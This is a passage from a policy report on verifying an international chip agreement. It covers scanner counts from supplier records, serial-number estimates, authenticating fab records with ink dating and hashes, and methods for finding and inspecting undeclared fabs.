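Either calculation alone might contain a clerical error, but if both suppliers' records implied 33 scanners, that would be good evidence that the company had built, or was about to build, three more than it reported. Counting wafer stages would provide a third check. A company that makes its own stages, lenses and lasers would be much harder to test this way.

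For now, some Chinese scanners contain foreign parts that inspectors could trace. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's main machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry sources told the newspaper that the lenses could have come from China's secondary market.

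If Zeiss is right, each of those lenses must have come from an ASML scanner or from a stock of ASML spares, and its serial number should show which. Tracing a lens this way would confirm that the Chinese scanner existed and could explain what had happened to an old ASML machine that seemed to be missing. It would also stop a state from counting an ASML scanner as complete when its lens was in another machine.

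That trail will probably disappear as domestic companies replace foreign suppliers. Huawei's investment arm has put money into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics, and Beijing RSLaser, which makes light sources. Inspectors will need delivery records from companies like these too, so a chip agreement should cover the makers of lenses, lasers and stages from the beginning, even while their sales are small.

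### Estimating a total from serial numbers

If a toolmaker numbers its machines in order, inspectors can estimate how many it has built from a sample of the numbers. Allied statisticians did this in the Second World War to estimate German tank production. When *k* is the number of machines seen and *m* is the highest serial number among them, the estimated total *N* is:

*N* = *m* + *m* ÷ *k* − 1

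Suppose inspectors see ten Chinese etchers at various fabs, and the highest serial number is 92. The estimated number built is 92 + 9.2 − 1, or about 100. Ten numbers scattered at random up to 92 are about nine apart on average, so the last machine built is probably about nine past the highest one seen.

The margin of error is fairly wide. With ten numbers from a total of 100, the standard deviation is about 9. If the company had built 122 machines, inspectors would still see no number above 92 about one time in twenty. Thirty numbers would narrow the margin considerably.

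The method can fail in several ways:

- The company may not have started at 1, or may have skipped numbers or used a code.
- It may number different models in separate series, so that two machines share a number.
- The sample may not be random. If the state sent its newest 20 machines to a hidden fab, inspectors would see only older numbers and the estimate would be too low.
- The state may replace the serial plates before inspectors arrive.

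The third problem is the most serious, because inspectors mostly see the machines that a state chooses to show them. They could look for serial numbers in sources the state had less reason to tamper with, such as repair invoices, spare-parts orders, old photographs and the memories of service engineers. They could also apply the formula to numbered components. A toolmaker that replaced the serial plate on a scanner might forget the numbers on the scanner's laser, stage and power supplies, each from another company's series.

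A declaration that is supposed to list every machine allows a simpler test. If it listed 85 etchers with serial numbers running up to 92, seven numbers would be missing, and inspectors could ask the state to account for each one. The formula is useful only when there may be machines with serial numbers above the highest one listed.

Perhaps five to 20 home-built immersion scanners exist, so inspectors would do better to ask about each one than to estimate the total. Estimating totals from serial numbers would be more useful for etchers and deposition tools, which companies build in much larger quantities.

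### China's EUV prototype

A machine that has produced nothing may be the hardest to find from production records. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a secure Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype EUV scanner in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor. According to two people with knowledge of the project, the machine could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

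*Innovation under Pressure* cites the report's account of false names and secure entry systems as an example of unreliable coverage. But there is little doubt now that China has an EUV programme. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing the technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

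China still seems years away from a usable EUV scanner. A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate EUV light source that month. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. Jo writes that 15 watts is far below what commercial chipmaking requires, and that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV scanner within ten years. A state would have little military or commercial reason to hide a machine that cannot make chips, but it might well want to hide its engineers' progress.

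None of the fab checks would find the prototype. It has no output to compare with capacity, and it would use very little resist. It may also be the only machine of its kind, in which case there is no series of serial numbers to check. Purchases are a better lead, but Reuters reports that the project salvaged parts from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand, and sometimes hid the final buyer behind chains of companies. It also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Inspectors would have to trace lenses, mirrors and stages that had left their original machines years before.

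The salvaged parts may be relevant to the June 2026 dispute between American officials and ASML. A Chinese prototype containing some ASML parts would be consistent with ASML's count and could explain why American officials thought something in China was producing EUV light, but this is only a guess.

A state could also omit the prototype without its negotiators knowing. Reuters describes recruits working under false names and isolated teams at Huawei that do not know what the others are building. The officials who compile a tool list might know as little about the project as South Africa's guides knew about the armour-piercing work at Somchem. An agreement would need to require someone with authority over secret programmes to sign the declaration, and to state that a prototype must be declared even if it has never printed a chip.

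## Establishing that the records are genuine

Most of the records used in these checks would come from the state under inspection. It could forge old records, alter real ones, or have kept false ones from the start. Inspectors can often detect forgery and alteration by examining the records themselves, but they need evidence from other sources to catch entries that were false when first written.

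### Dating South Africa's paper

South Africa would not let the full set of its original enrichment records leave the country. It gave the IAEA copies of several thousand records, along with some samples of the originals, because copies carry none of the original ink. In the PNNL transcript, Perricos says the agency had never before tested whether records were authentic. The FBI and agencies from other countries dated the samples and came back with "the right dates", and the results they presented to the inspectors all agreed.

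This is good evidence against a late forgery. South Africa ordered the dismantling of its weapons in February 1990, and inspections began in November 1991. A forger would have had less than two years to rewrite logs going back to the 1970s, using paper and ink that could mislead several laboratories.

The laboratories tested only samples, however, and the inspectors' account gives neither their number nor the margin of error in the dates. The number matters a great deal. If inspectors choose pages at random and the test never fails:

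chance of missing every forged page = (1 − share of pages forged)^(pages tested)

If 5 percent of the pages were forgeries, a sample of 50 pages would miss them all about 8 percent of the time. At 1 percent, the same sample would miss them all about 60 percent of the time, and inspectors would need 300 pages to reduce that chance to 5 percent. The forged share could be small, since three months of hidden production would take up less than 2 percent of a fifteen-year log. Extra samples from the shutdowns and other periods that the team reviewed most closely would make inspectors more likely to find a forgery.

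Dating the ink also cannot show that an operator wrote the truth in 1979. Nobody expected inspectors at the time, so operators had little reason to deceive them, but that argument rests on motive rather than on dating.

The inspector who reconstructed the plant's output also trusted the records because, after working through them for a while, he began to recognise the operators' "idiosyncrasies", which he did not think anyone could fake. He knew the logs extremely well, but this was an impression, and he describes no test of whether he could tell a real page from a forged one. Experts can be badly wrong about this kind of thing. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (Reeves-McLaren, 2026) cites a blind survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscopy images from AI-generated ones and were right 40–51 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The comparison is loose, because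 fifteen years of logs give a reader far more to go on than a single image.

Inspectors could test whether the logs are genuine by comparing the handwriting with staff rosters and payroll records. If an operator's handwriting appeared in the log during a week when the payroll showed him on leave, the discrepancy would need to be explained.

### Other evidence in paper records

In *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022) discuss how to authenticate a plant's records, using the Norwegian research reactor JEEP II as a test case. They consider paper hard to date over a few decades, and a forger may find old, unused paper. Ink is more promising because manufacturers sold some ingredients only in certain years and others break down with age. The speed of that breakdown depends on storage, so this second method works best for comparing pages stored together.

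Ultraviolet and infrared light can show that a page contains two different inks. Writing also leaves dents in the sheets underneath. Specialised equipment can detect these dents up to seven sheets down and on documents up to 60 years old. A page that someone slipped into a logbook later would probably lack the dents from the page above it.

Paper can also pick up evidence that nobody meant to record. In May 2008 North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages from its Yongbyon reactor and reprocessing plant to support its account of its plutonium. According to the Arms Control Association, they included daily logs, production notes and receipts going back to 1986. Reuters' *New doubts seen on N.Korean nuclear plan* cites a Washington Post report that the pages carried traces of highly enriched uranium, which raised the question of whether North Korea had a second route to a bomb. The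 traces could not show where the paper had picked them up.

### What a fab's computers record

A modern fab keeps most of its records on computers. Digital files have no ink that inspectors can date, and anyone with the right access can change them. But a fab records much more than South Africa's operators did, so a forger has more to get right.

*Semiconductor Fabs III*, an essay by a fab engineer, describes the manufacturing execution system, the database that controls production. The system sends each lot, typically 25 wafers, from machine to machine and checks that the next machine is fit to receive it. It also records which machines processed the lot and when.

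The machines meanwhile log their own temperatures, pressures, voltages and positions. The essay's illustrative fab has 1,000 tools with 250 signals each, and each signal produces 500 kilobytes an hour:

1,000 × 250 × 500 kB = 125 gigabytes an hour, or about 1,000 terabytes a year

Maintenance tickets may be the most useful of these records for checking a tool list, because technicians write them to help each other and include odd details. One example ticket in the essay records that a part lost power when wafer 13 was ten seconds into a step. If the ticket is genuine, the production database should place that wafer in that machine at that moment, and the machine's own log should show the failure. Another ticket lists the serial numbers of three replacement parts, which a supplier should have sold if the ticket is genuine.

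Even genuine records from a fab's different systems don't agree perfectly. *From Fab to Forecast*, a guide by the data consultancy Hakkoda, warns that these systems define a lot or a step differently and that their timestamps don't always align. Inspectors should expect many small mismatches and be suspicious of a fab that has none.

### Which records are independent

| Record | Who could alter it | What might contradict it |
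|---|---|---|
| Production-control database | The fab | Customers' receipts, lot numbers on chips |
| Logs inside tools | The fab, perhaps the toolmaker | Copies in the toolmaker's support systems |
| Maintenance tickets | The fab | Parts sales, service engineers' invoices |
| Suppliers' copies | The supplier | Shipping papers, audited accounts |
| Customers' copies | The customer | The chips themselves |

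The first three records come from different systems, but one management controls them all and could order staff to make them agree.

Internal agreement still has some value when the records measure different things. At JEEP II, one set of instruments detected radiation and another measured how much the cooling water warmed up. Reistad and colleagues compared the two records for 6 February 2010, when the reactor shut down six times. The radiation readings survived as a digital file, and the temperatures were on a paper roll. A forger who wanted to remove one shutdown would have had to alter both records consistently. But a single institute held both, so it could have done this without outside help.

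A state that wants to forge records held by separate organisations needs their help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has a 10 percent chance of persuading any one company to falsify its records. If a supplier, a customer and a freight company decide independently, the chance of persuading all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If the state owns all three, the chance may be close to 10 percent, so inspectors should count their records as little more than one source.

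Financial auditors follow a similar principle. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of American public companies, rates evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. How the evidence arrives also matters, and the PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025) describes a new requirement for auditors to evaluate outside information that they receive electronically through the company they are auditing. The same reasoning supports having toolmakers send their delivery lists straight to the inspectorate.

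Inspectors could also check the fab's records against chips held by customers, which are harder to alter than a file. According to nacicankaya's 2026 essay *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, modern processors carry a unique number that typically encodes the chip's production lot, wafer and position on the wafer. The fab writes the number by blowing tiny fuses that nobody can restore, and an inspector can read it through test pins without opening the chip. Inspectors could buy chips on the open market and look up their lots in the fab's production database. A missing lot would suggest that the fab had left some of its production out of the database.

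### Publishing a fingerprint of the records

A company can also keep its records secret now and let others check later that they haven't changed. To do this, it publishes a hash of the file, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and if the hash function is secure, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. If the company hands over the file in ten years, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published hash. Reistad and colleagues hashed a week of JEEP II's readings, reducing a 4.9-megabyte file to 128 characters.

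If a record is short or predictable, such as a serial number, someone could uncover it by hashing every possible value until one matched, so the company should add a secret random number before hashing it. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose adding a second random number that inspectors supply. The company must then have made the hash between receiving that number and the hash's publication, which dates the hash more precisely than a laboratory can date ink.

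A company with millions of records would arrange them in a Merkle tree. It hashes each record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. It publishes only the root. To prove later that a particular record was in the set, it reveals that record and one hash from each level of the tree, about 20 hashes for a million records, while keeping the other records secret.

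In an essay, nacicankaya urges TSMC to do this with its records of chip numbers and to publish a new root whenever it adds a batch. This is meant to stop an insider from erasing evidence of smuggled chips and give future inspectors a trustworthy list of the AI chips that exist. Both smuggling and disloyal insiders are real problems. In December 2025, American authorities shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips to China. In August 2025, Taiwan detained three people over the alleged theft of TSMC's process secrets.

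The essay's best argument is that if TSMC locks its records now, a government will find it harder to claim later that someone pressured the company into changing them. This would cost very little. The proposal depends on TSMC having kept a full archive of chip numbers, which nacicankaya infers from industry practice.

Toolmakers could do the same. ASML could publish the root of its worldwide delivery list without naming a customer. Inspectors would later know that the list predated any dispute about a particular state's declaration.

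States could commit to their declarations before they are willing to reveal them. Philippe and colleagues designed a scheme like this for North Korea, which might fear handing over a list of targets. They divide the map into 151,200 points and give each one an entry in the tree, including points with nothing to declare. If inspectors suspected a site, North Korea would have to show whether it had declared that point, without revealing any others. If it had not, a special inspection would follow.

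The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests using publicly available random numbers to choose which missile silos a state must show to be empty. Chip inspectors could use such numbers to choose which records a fab must open, so that neither side could influence the sample.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the company published the hash, but the file could already have been false or incomplete. If a fab never entered a scanner in its database, the hash will still match.

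The essay on TSMC dismisses this worry as "somewhat contrived", because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments really wanted them, and to get TSMC's cooperation without any outsider noticing or whistleblower reporting it. This argument is fairly convincing for TSMC's past production, but much less so for a state-owned fab whose government expects an agreement, because that government has a reason to hide machines before it commits to anything. Philippe and colleagues still rely on inspections to test whether a declaration is correct and complete.

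A company could also prepare several versions of its records, publish a hash of each, and later reveal whichever version suited it. A public register that accepted only one signed hash a month from each company would make this difficult, especially if each new hash also covered the previous one.

Using hashes also requires the company to preserve the original file exactly, because converting a database to a newer format changes its hash even if every entry stays the same.

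The cryptography may not last as long as the records either. On 3 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new discovery that threatens algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency declined to identify the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether hash functions are affected. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions, so that a commitment stays secure as long as one of them does. They also suggest renewing commitments if doubts arise about a function. Companies would need to do this before anyone could exploit the weakness.

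### Forging and auditing records with AI

AI makes a consistent false history much easier to produce. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (Taloni, 2025), researchers used GPT-4o to invent patient data for three fictional eye studies. In the first 12 datasets, 103 of 304 forensic tests found signs of fabrication, such as clinic visits at weekends and names that did not fit the patient's gender. After the researchers wrote detailed instructions for avoiding such mistakes, only 14 of 304 did, and four of the 12 new datasets passed as authentic. The experiment dates from November 2024, and today's models would probably do better.

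Newer models still make mistakes when they have little to work from. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) gave three models summary statistics for hip-fracture patients and had each invent 1,000 records. The models matched the averages they were given with varying accuracy, but were less reliable on the relationships between variables, which were not supplied. In the worst case, a correlation was off by 0.71. This is only mildly reassuring, because each model had a single attempt and the test involved no attempt to deceive anyone. A fab would also have genuine records to start from and could change only the entries that involve hidden machines.

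Reeves-McLaren recommends asking for raw instrument files, whose timestamps, calibration settings and detector details all have to match the state of the instrument on a particular day. Outsiders rarely know enough to fake these details, but a fab's own engineers do, so they would find it easier to fake raw scanner logs than a scientist would to fake the files for an invented experiment.

AI can help inspectors too. The inspector in South Africa recalculated fifteen years of operations by hand. Software could now follow every lot through a fab and flag any wafer recorded in two machines at once. Chemists already run large automated checks. Reeves-McLaren cites one that covered more than 3,000 supporting data files from a chemistry journal and found outright errors in about 30 percent of one type of measurement. If a fab's records contained errors at anything near that rate, inspectors would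 have to pick out a few deliberate changes from thousands of honest mistakes.

The forger can run the same software first and fix every contradiction it finds, but the software can't catch conflicts with records the forger has never seen. Better AI therefore makes suppliers' and customers' records more valuable relative to the fab's own. This is another reason for inspectors to withhold outside records from the fab until it has submitted its own, or at least a hash of them.

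### Records to keep before an agreement

Companies routinely delete the records that inspectors would need. At the JEEP II reactor, staff were supposed to discard paper chart rolls after five years, according to a label on the shelves, but about 75 rolls survived. Semiconductor Digest also gives five years as an example of how long a fab might have to keep data online. Some immersion scanners are about twenty years old, so many of their early records may already be gone.

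Governments don't need a treaty to stop further losses. Each could order its fabs, toolmakers, brokers and leasing companies to keep:

- delivery, installation, transfer and scrapping papers for the life of each machine and for some years afterwards;
- all maintenance tickets and lot histories;
- full logs from scanners, and for other tools summaries plus a few randomly chosen weeks a year;
- the software needed to read these files.

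Most of this data would take little storage. Semiconductor Digest estimated that five years of maintenance records for 1,000 tools would fill 50–100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The raw signals would take far more, about 1,000 terabytes a year for the fab in the engineer's essay, so the rule should require only samples of them from most tools.

Companies should also note who can interpret the records. Reistad and colleagues would have struggled to understand some entries without the help of a staff member who had long experience of running JEEP II. In South Africa, the inspectors needed the plant's scientists for the same reason.

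A state with something to hide could claim that its records had been lost or destroyed instead of forging them, as Reistad and colleagues point out. The retention rule should therefore have a public starting date, and an eventual agreement should treat any gap after that date as a discrepancy for the state to explain. Storing a second copy elsewhere would make an accidental loss less likely and a false claim of loss harder to sustain. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, argue for neutral verification authorities in the chip industry. Such an authority could hold encrypted copies until an agreement took effect.

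Inspectors should not destroy such records after using them, because later inspectors may need to consult them. In South Africa, the IAEA team recommended destroying the weapons archive after three months, and Perricos recalls burning truckloads of papers in the desert. But tool histories are far less dangerous than bomb designs. Publishing a hash of the records would not replace keeping them, because a hash can only be used to check a file that somebody still has.

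## Searching for undeclared fabs and choosing sites to visit

Inspectors can learn from records that a scanner is missing, but they still have to find the building it is in. They should draw up their own list of possible fabs before they see the state's declaration, because analysts who have the official list will tend to let it guide their search. The inspector who estimated South Africa's production of highly enriched uranium took a similar precaution by giving his figure before he learned the declared one.

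Inspectors can also compare their independent list with the declaration to test how well they search, just as they use the declaration to check suppliers' delivery lists. If, for example, the state declares 100 fabs and the inspectors had already found only 90 of them, they have probably missed more than a tenth of any hidden fabs.

### Signs of a fab

A fab needs a large cleanroom, steady electricity, extremely pure water and a constant supply of gases and chemicals. The table gives rough judgements of how well each sign would distinguish a fab from other buildings. A volume fab makes chips in large quantities, while a research line has a small set of tools for developing a process.

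| Sign | Volume fab | Small research line |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Fairly distinctive, but display factories and data centres look similar | Looks like an office or workshop |
| Power connection | Large and steady, like that of a data centre or smelter | Lost among ordinary businesses |
| Ultrapure water plant | Distinctive, though display, solar and drug factories have them too | Small units fit indoors |
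| Gas supply | Distinctive if the mix includes gases for etching and deposition | A few cylinders, much like a university's |
| Construction permits and environmental filings | Very useful if honest, but the state controls them | Often none, if the building already exists |
| Job advertisements | Distinctive when they ask for lithography or etching engineers | A secret project can recruit privately |
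| Supplier service visits | Very distinctive, because engineers see the machines | Very distinctive, unless the owner does its own repairs |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Varies | Varies, but may be the only lead |

The best evidence on satellite images comes from data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, mainly from their cooling equipment. An image classifier they cite recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, though they caution that this is a single study. Cooling towers are more distinctive beside small buildings, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings.

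A large fab can draw 100 megawatts or more, so its cooling equipment would be hard to hide. But cooling towers are less surprising on a very large building, so analysts would have to distinguish a fab from other factories by its gas tanks, water treatment and air handling.

Electricity records have a similar limitation. Koopmanschap and Barten list fabs among the plants whose constant demand makes data centres hard to pick out, and data centres could just as easily make a fab hard to pick out. The records are more useful for checking what an owner says about a building. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests combining them with satellite images to confirm that closed fabs stay closed.

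A state could try to hide a fab's power supply by burying the transmission line, but Scher and colleagues point out that this takes a long time and that the digging would be visible to satellites. They also consider electricity data less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments could share it with inspectors more easily. A state could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for a large fab. A cheaper option would be to put the fab next to a power station or a smelter. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists similar ways of hiding a data centre, including building it underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water.

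An underground hall is easier to detect during construction than after it is finished. Defense One (2021) reports that analysts at a Stanford research centre could not see a centrifuge hall being built inside a mountain at Natanz in Iran, so they used software to track the construction workers around it. They estimated that Iran was 18 to 24 months from finishing. Inspectors who arrive after a fab is complete will need archived images to track its construction this way.

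Satellite images are less reliable for identifying a building's purpose. In June 2025 the IAEA's director general reported that a new building at Yongbyon in North Korea had dimensions and features similar to those of a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson. The Center for Strategic and International Studies examined the images and noted that North Korea had declared neither building. Comparing buildings this way can mislead, however. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recounts a former IAEA official's claim that Syria was building a centrifuge plant identical to one supplied to Libya, but independent analysts who looked at the site reached a different conclusion. A suspected fab could likewise turn out to be a display factory.

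Permits and filings can answer some of these questions, but they need checking too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite images with public documents for data centres in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee. It found inconsistencies and concluded that analysts could not rely on permits, official timelines and company publications alone. Neither data centre was a secret military project, so filings for a fab that a state wanted to hide would probably be much less accurate.

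Inspectors might also look for a fab's emissions. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) count environmental monitoring over wide areas among the most promising ways to verify nuclear disarmament without entering sites. Fabs use fluorinated gases to etch films and clean equipment, and some of the gas escapes. But other industries also release these gases, and a fab can destroy most of them before they reach the chimney, so detecting them is probably more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one.

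The people who work on chipmaking tools may be the best source of information about undeclared fabs. A service engineer can recognize a scanner, which no satellite can do. Inspectors could ask suppliers for every address their engineers had visited, including those of customers that aren't chipmakers. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. If several lithography specialists left their jobs in the same year and none appeared at another company, inspectors would have reason to ask where they went.

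### How a research line differs

A research line with one or two scanners could fit inside an ordinary industrial building and might draw a megawatt or two. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a data centre drawing about 1 megawatt uses the same kind of chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One drawing about 0.1 megawatts fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside. A research line would be bulkier, but it should also be hard to recognise from outside.

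The EUV project in Shenzhen shows how well a state can keep such work secret, though the secrecy was imperfect. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that one former ASML engineer recognised old co-workers who were using false names. Reuters learned of the project from people who knew about it, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone found the laboratory through its power or water supply.

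A research line would make few chips, so missing one matters less than missing a high-volume fab. But a research line could help a state develop a better process, and it could hold scanners that the state would later move to a larger building. A scanner in a crate uses no water, gas or power, so inspectors would have to rely on records and informants to find it.

### Views on whether a state could hide a fab

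Most published opinion holds that hiding an advanced fab would be very hard. Scher and Thiergart write that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that regulations with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. A later MIRI post cites ASML's monopoly on EUV scanners, TSMC's production of around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the dominance of two or three companies in the special memory that AI chips need. It concludes that the supply chain would be "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate", though it notes that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

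Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre a violator would need, however little computing power a violation comes to require. Hidden data centres would therefore undermine an agreement before hidden fabs did. This argument is persuasive for a state that has to build a new fab, but less so for one that could quietly add a few scanners to an existing factory.

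Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which presents a scenario for a US–China agreement, calls control of new chips "easy" because only a few factories can make AI chips and the two governments could send auditors to them. That may well be true of well-known factories, such as those of TSMC, Intel and SMIC, but the post does not explain how auditors would find an undeclared one.

All these arguments rest on how concentrated advanced chipmaking is today, and they weaken as China builds more of its own tools.

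The search for Huawei's factories is the nearest thing to a real test. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* describes a presentation in which SIA, the American chip industry's trade association, linked five Chinese fabs to the company. These included a logic fab run by Shenzhen Pensun Technology, a memory fab that had belonged to Fujian Jinhua, and SwaySure's fab. Later the Financial Times identified Huawei as the main force behind three sites in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* reports that the newspaper relied on satellite images, visits to the area, and several people familiar with the matter. The three factories shared a distinctive style and had been built quickly.

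These cases support the view that a big fab is hard to hide. Huawei had obscured its role, but the buildings were in plain sight, and it took informants to connect them with the company. The evidence is one-sided, though, because it includes only the secret fabs that were found.

### What two lists both miss

Inspectors can estimate how many fabs they have missed if they compile two lists from different sources. Suppose one team uses satellite images and finds 80 fabs, while another uses permits and supplier records and finds 70. The teams do not consult each other, and 56 fabs appear on both lists. (These numbers are illustrative.)

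The satellite team found 56 of the 70 fabs on the other list, or 80 percent. If it was equally good at finding all the other fabs, its 80 sites are about 80 percent of the total:

estimated total = 80 × 70 ÷ 56 = 100

Together the lists contain 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 different fabs, so about six are on neither. The estimate's standard deviation is about three fabs, so the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from none to a dozen. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, by catching and marking some and then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

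The method assumes that being on one list does not make a fab more or less likely to be on the other. Concealment breaks this assumption, because a state hiding a fab will disguise the building, keep it out of the permit register and pay its suppliers through another company. A fab missing from one list will therefore probably be missing from the other too.

The resulting error can be large. Imagine that a country has 80 ordinary fabs and 20 hidden ones. Each team finds 90 percent of the ordinary fabs but only 10 percent of the hidden ones, so each list has 72 + 2 = 74 sites. About 65 of them appear on both:

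estimated total = 74 × 74 ÷ 65 ≈ 84

The two lists together contain 83 fabs, so the inspectors would conclude that they had missed about one, when they had actually missed 17. The estimate mostly reflects the ordinary fabs, because those make up nearly all of both lists.

Teams that share information cause the same kind of error. If the satellite team looks only at addresses in the permit register, the lists will overlap heavily and the search will seem more complete than it is. The opposite error is possible when each source tends to find what the other misses. For example, if satellite images mostly reveal isolated new plants and job advertisements mostly reveal fabs in cities, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

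If a state may be hiding something, inspectors should treat the result as a minimum. They can improve it by choosing sources that the state can't easily falsify together. A state can falsify its permits and electricity records with a single order, but it would have a harder time changing the addresses in a foreign toolmaker's service log. A third list would also let inspectors check whether fabs missing from one list are unusually likely to be missing from the others.

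### Random visits and targeted ones

The combined list will include many buildings that only might be fabs, and inspectors may not have time to enter them all. Choosing at random seems fair, and the host cannot predict it, but it works badly when violations are rare. Suppose two of 300 candidate buildings are undeclared fabs, and inspectors visit 60 at random. The chance that they miss both is:

(240 ÷ 300) × (239 ÷ 299) ≈ 64 percent

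Inspectors who visit 60 of the 300 sites have only about a 36 percent chance of finding at least one undeclared fab. To raise that to 90 percent, they would have to visit about 205 sites. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a fab once they are inside. If they recognised one only 80 percent of the time, their chance of finding at least one in 60 visits would fall to about 29 percent.

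Inspectors can do much better by ranking the buildings. A site would score highly if it had several independent signs, such as a water treatment plant, an unexplained power connection and visits from a toolmaker's engineers. Suppose 40 of the 300 score highly. Inspectors visit all 40 and spend the other 20 visits on a random selection of the remaining 260. The result depends on how often a hidden fab would get a high score:

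| Choice of 60 visits | Chance of finding at least one of two hidden fabs |
|---|---|
| All random | 36% |
| Targeted, if each hidden fab has an 80% chance of scoring highly | 97% |
| Targeted, if each has a 30% chance | 58% |
| Targeted, if hidden fabs never score highly | 15% |

The last row shows what might happen if the state learned how the scoring worked and designed its fabs to evade it. Inspectors should keep the weights secret and change them from time to time. They should also keep some random visits, so that a state that could evade the scoring would still face some risk.

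An agency with enough staff could avoid much of this problem. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, puts the IAEA's work at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. An inspectorate of that size could visit all 300 buildings. It could not visit every site that might hold a research line, because those would include thousands of ordinary workshops and laboratories.

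### Inside the building

To prepare, inspectors would start with the supplier records, past satellite images and any floor plans from the construction permit. The visit could then follow the order that the OPCW uses at chemical plants, according to Wasil and colleagues: a first tour, a detailed plan, a physical inspection, and a review of the records. The details below are a proposal, since nobody has inspected a fab for this purpose.

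Inspectors would read the serial plate on every immersion and EUV scanner and on a random sample of the process tools. Because a plate is easy to swap, they would also check the serial numbers on the lens and laser of a few scanners against the maker's records. During the count, other inspectors should watch the loading docks so that fab staff cannot move a machine from an unvisited room to one already checked.

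Most tools need power, cooling water, gases, vacuum and an exhaust, and many of the pipes run through a service level under the cleanroom. Inspectors can check the tool count there. If the cleanroom has 40 scanners but the service level has connections for 46, they should ask for an explanation of the other six. They should also follow each main pipe to its end, because one that disappears through a wall may supply a room that is not on the plan. Overhead wafer-transport tracks should be followed too, since SemiAnalysis described one at SMIC that led to a second building.

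**Removed machines.** A scanner stands on a heavy base that isolates it from vibration. Inspectors would look for signs that one had been removed, such as empty bases, capped pipes, cut cables, bolt holes and new patches of flooring. Fabs routinely replace tools, so these signs don't prove that a machine is hidden, but the declared history should record which machine stood there, when it left and where it went.

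**Floor plans.** Inspectors would compare the building's outside measurements with those of the rooms inside. If the outside is 180 metres long and the rooms and walls add up to 168, the other 12 metres could hold a corridor or a row of tools (invented figures). According to Baker, nuclear inspectors already verify the layout of declared facilities. Fab inspectors should also check the height and ask what lies under the floor, given the misleading account of the shed at Vastrap. Wasil and colleagues suggest that floor area could also set a limit on how many chips a fab can make, though it would be very rough.

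Inspectors should choose which staff to interview and speak to each person separately, without a manager present. Simple questions are probably best. A technician might mention spending the spring at an undeclared site, or two engineers might disagree about when a scanner left. Baker and colleagues think such inconsistencies could expose violations, but they are unsure how effective interviews would be because that depends on how well accomplices can lie.

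Interviews also give potential whistleblowers a chance to speak. Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could block employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person conversations as a partial answer. If inspectors interview many people on every visit, the state will find it harder to identify the one who reports something. Wasil and colleagues also describe an American programme that rewards people who report securities fraud with 10–30 percent of the resulting penalties, which in one case gave three whistleblowers $83 million to share. Money might tempt an engineer to report a hidden fab, but the engineer would also need a safe way to leave the country with their family.

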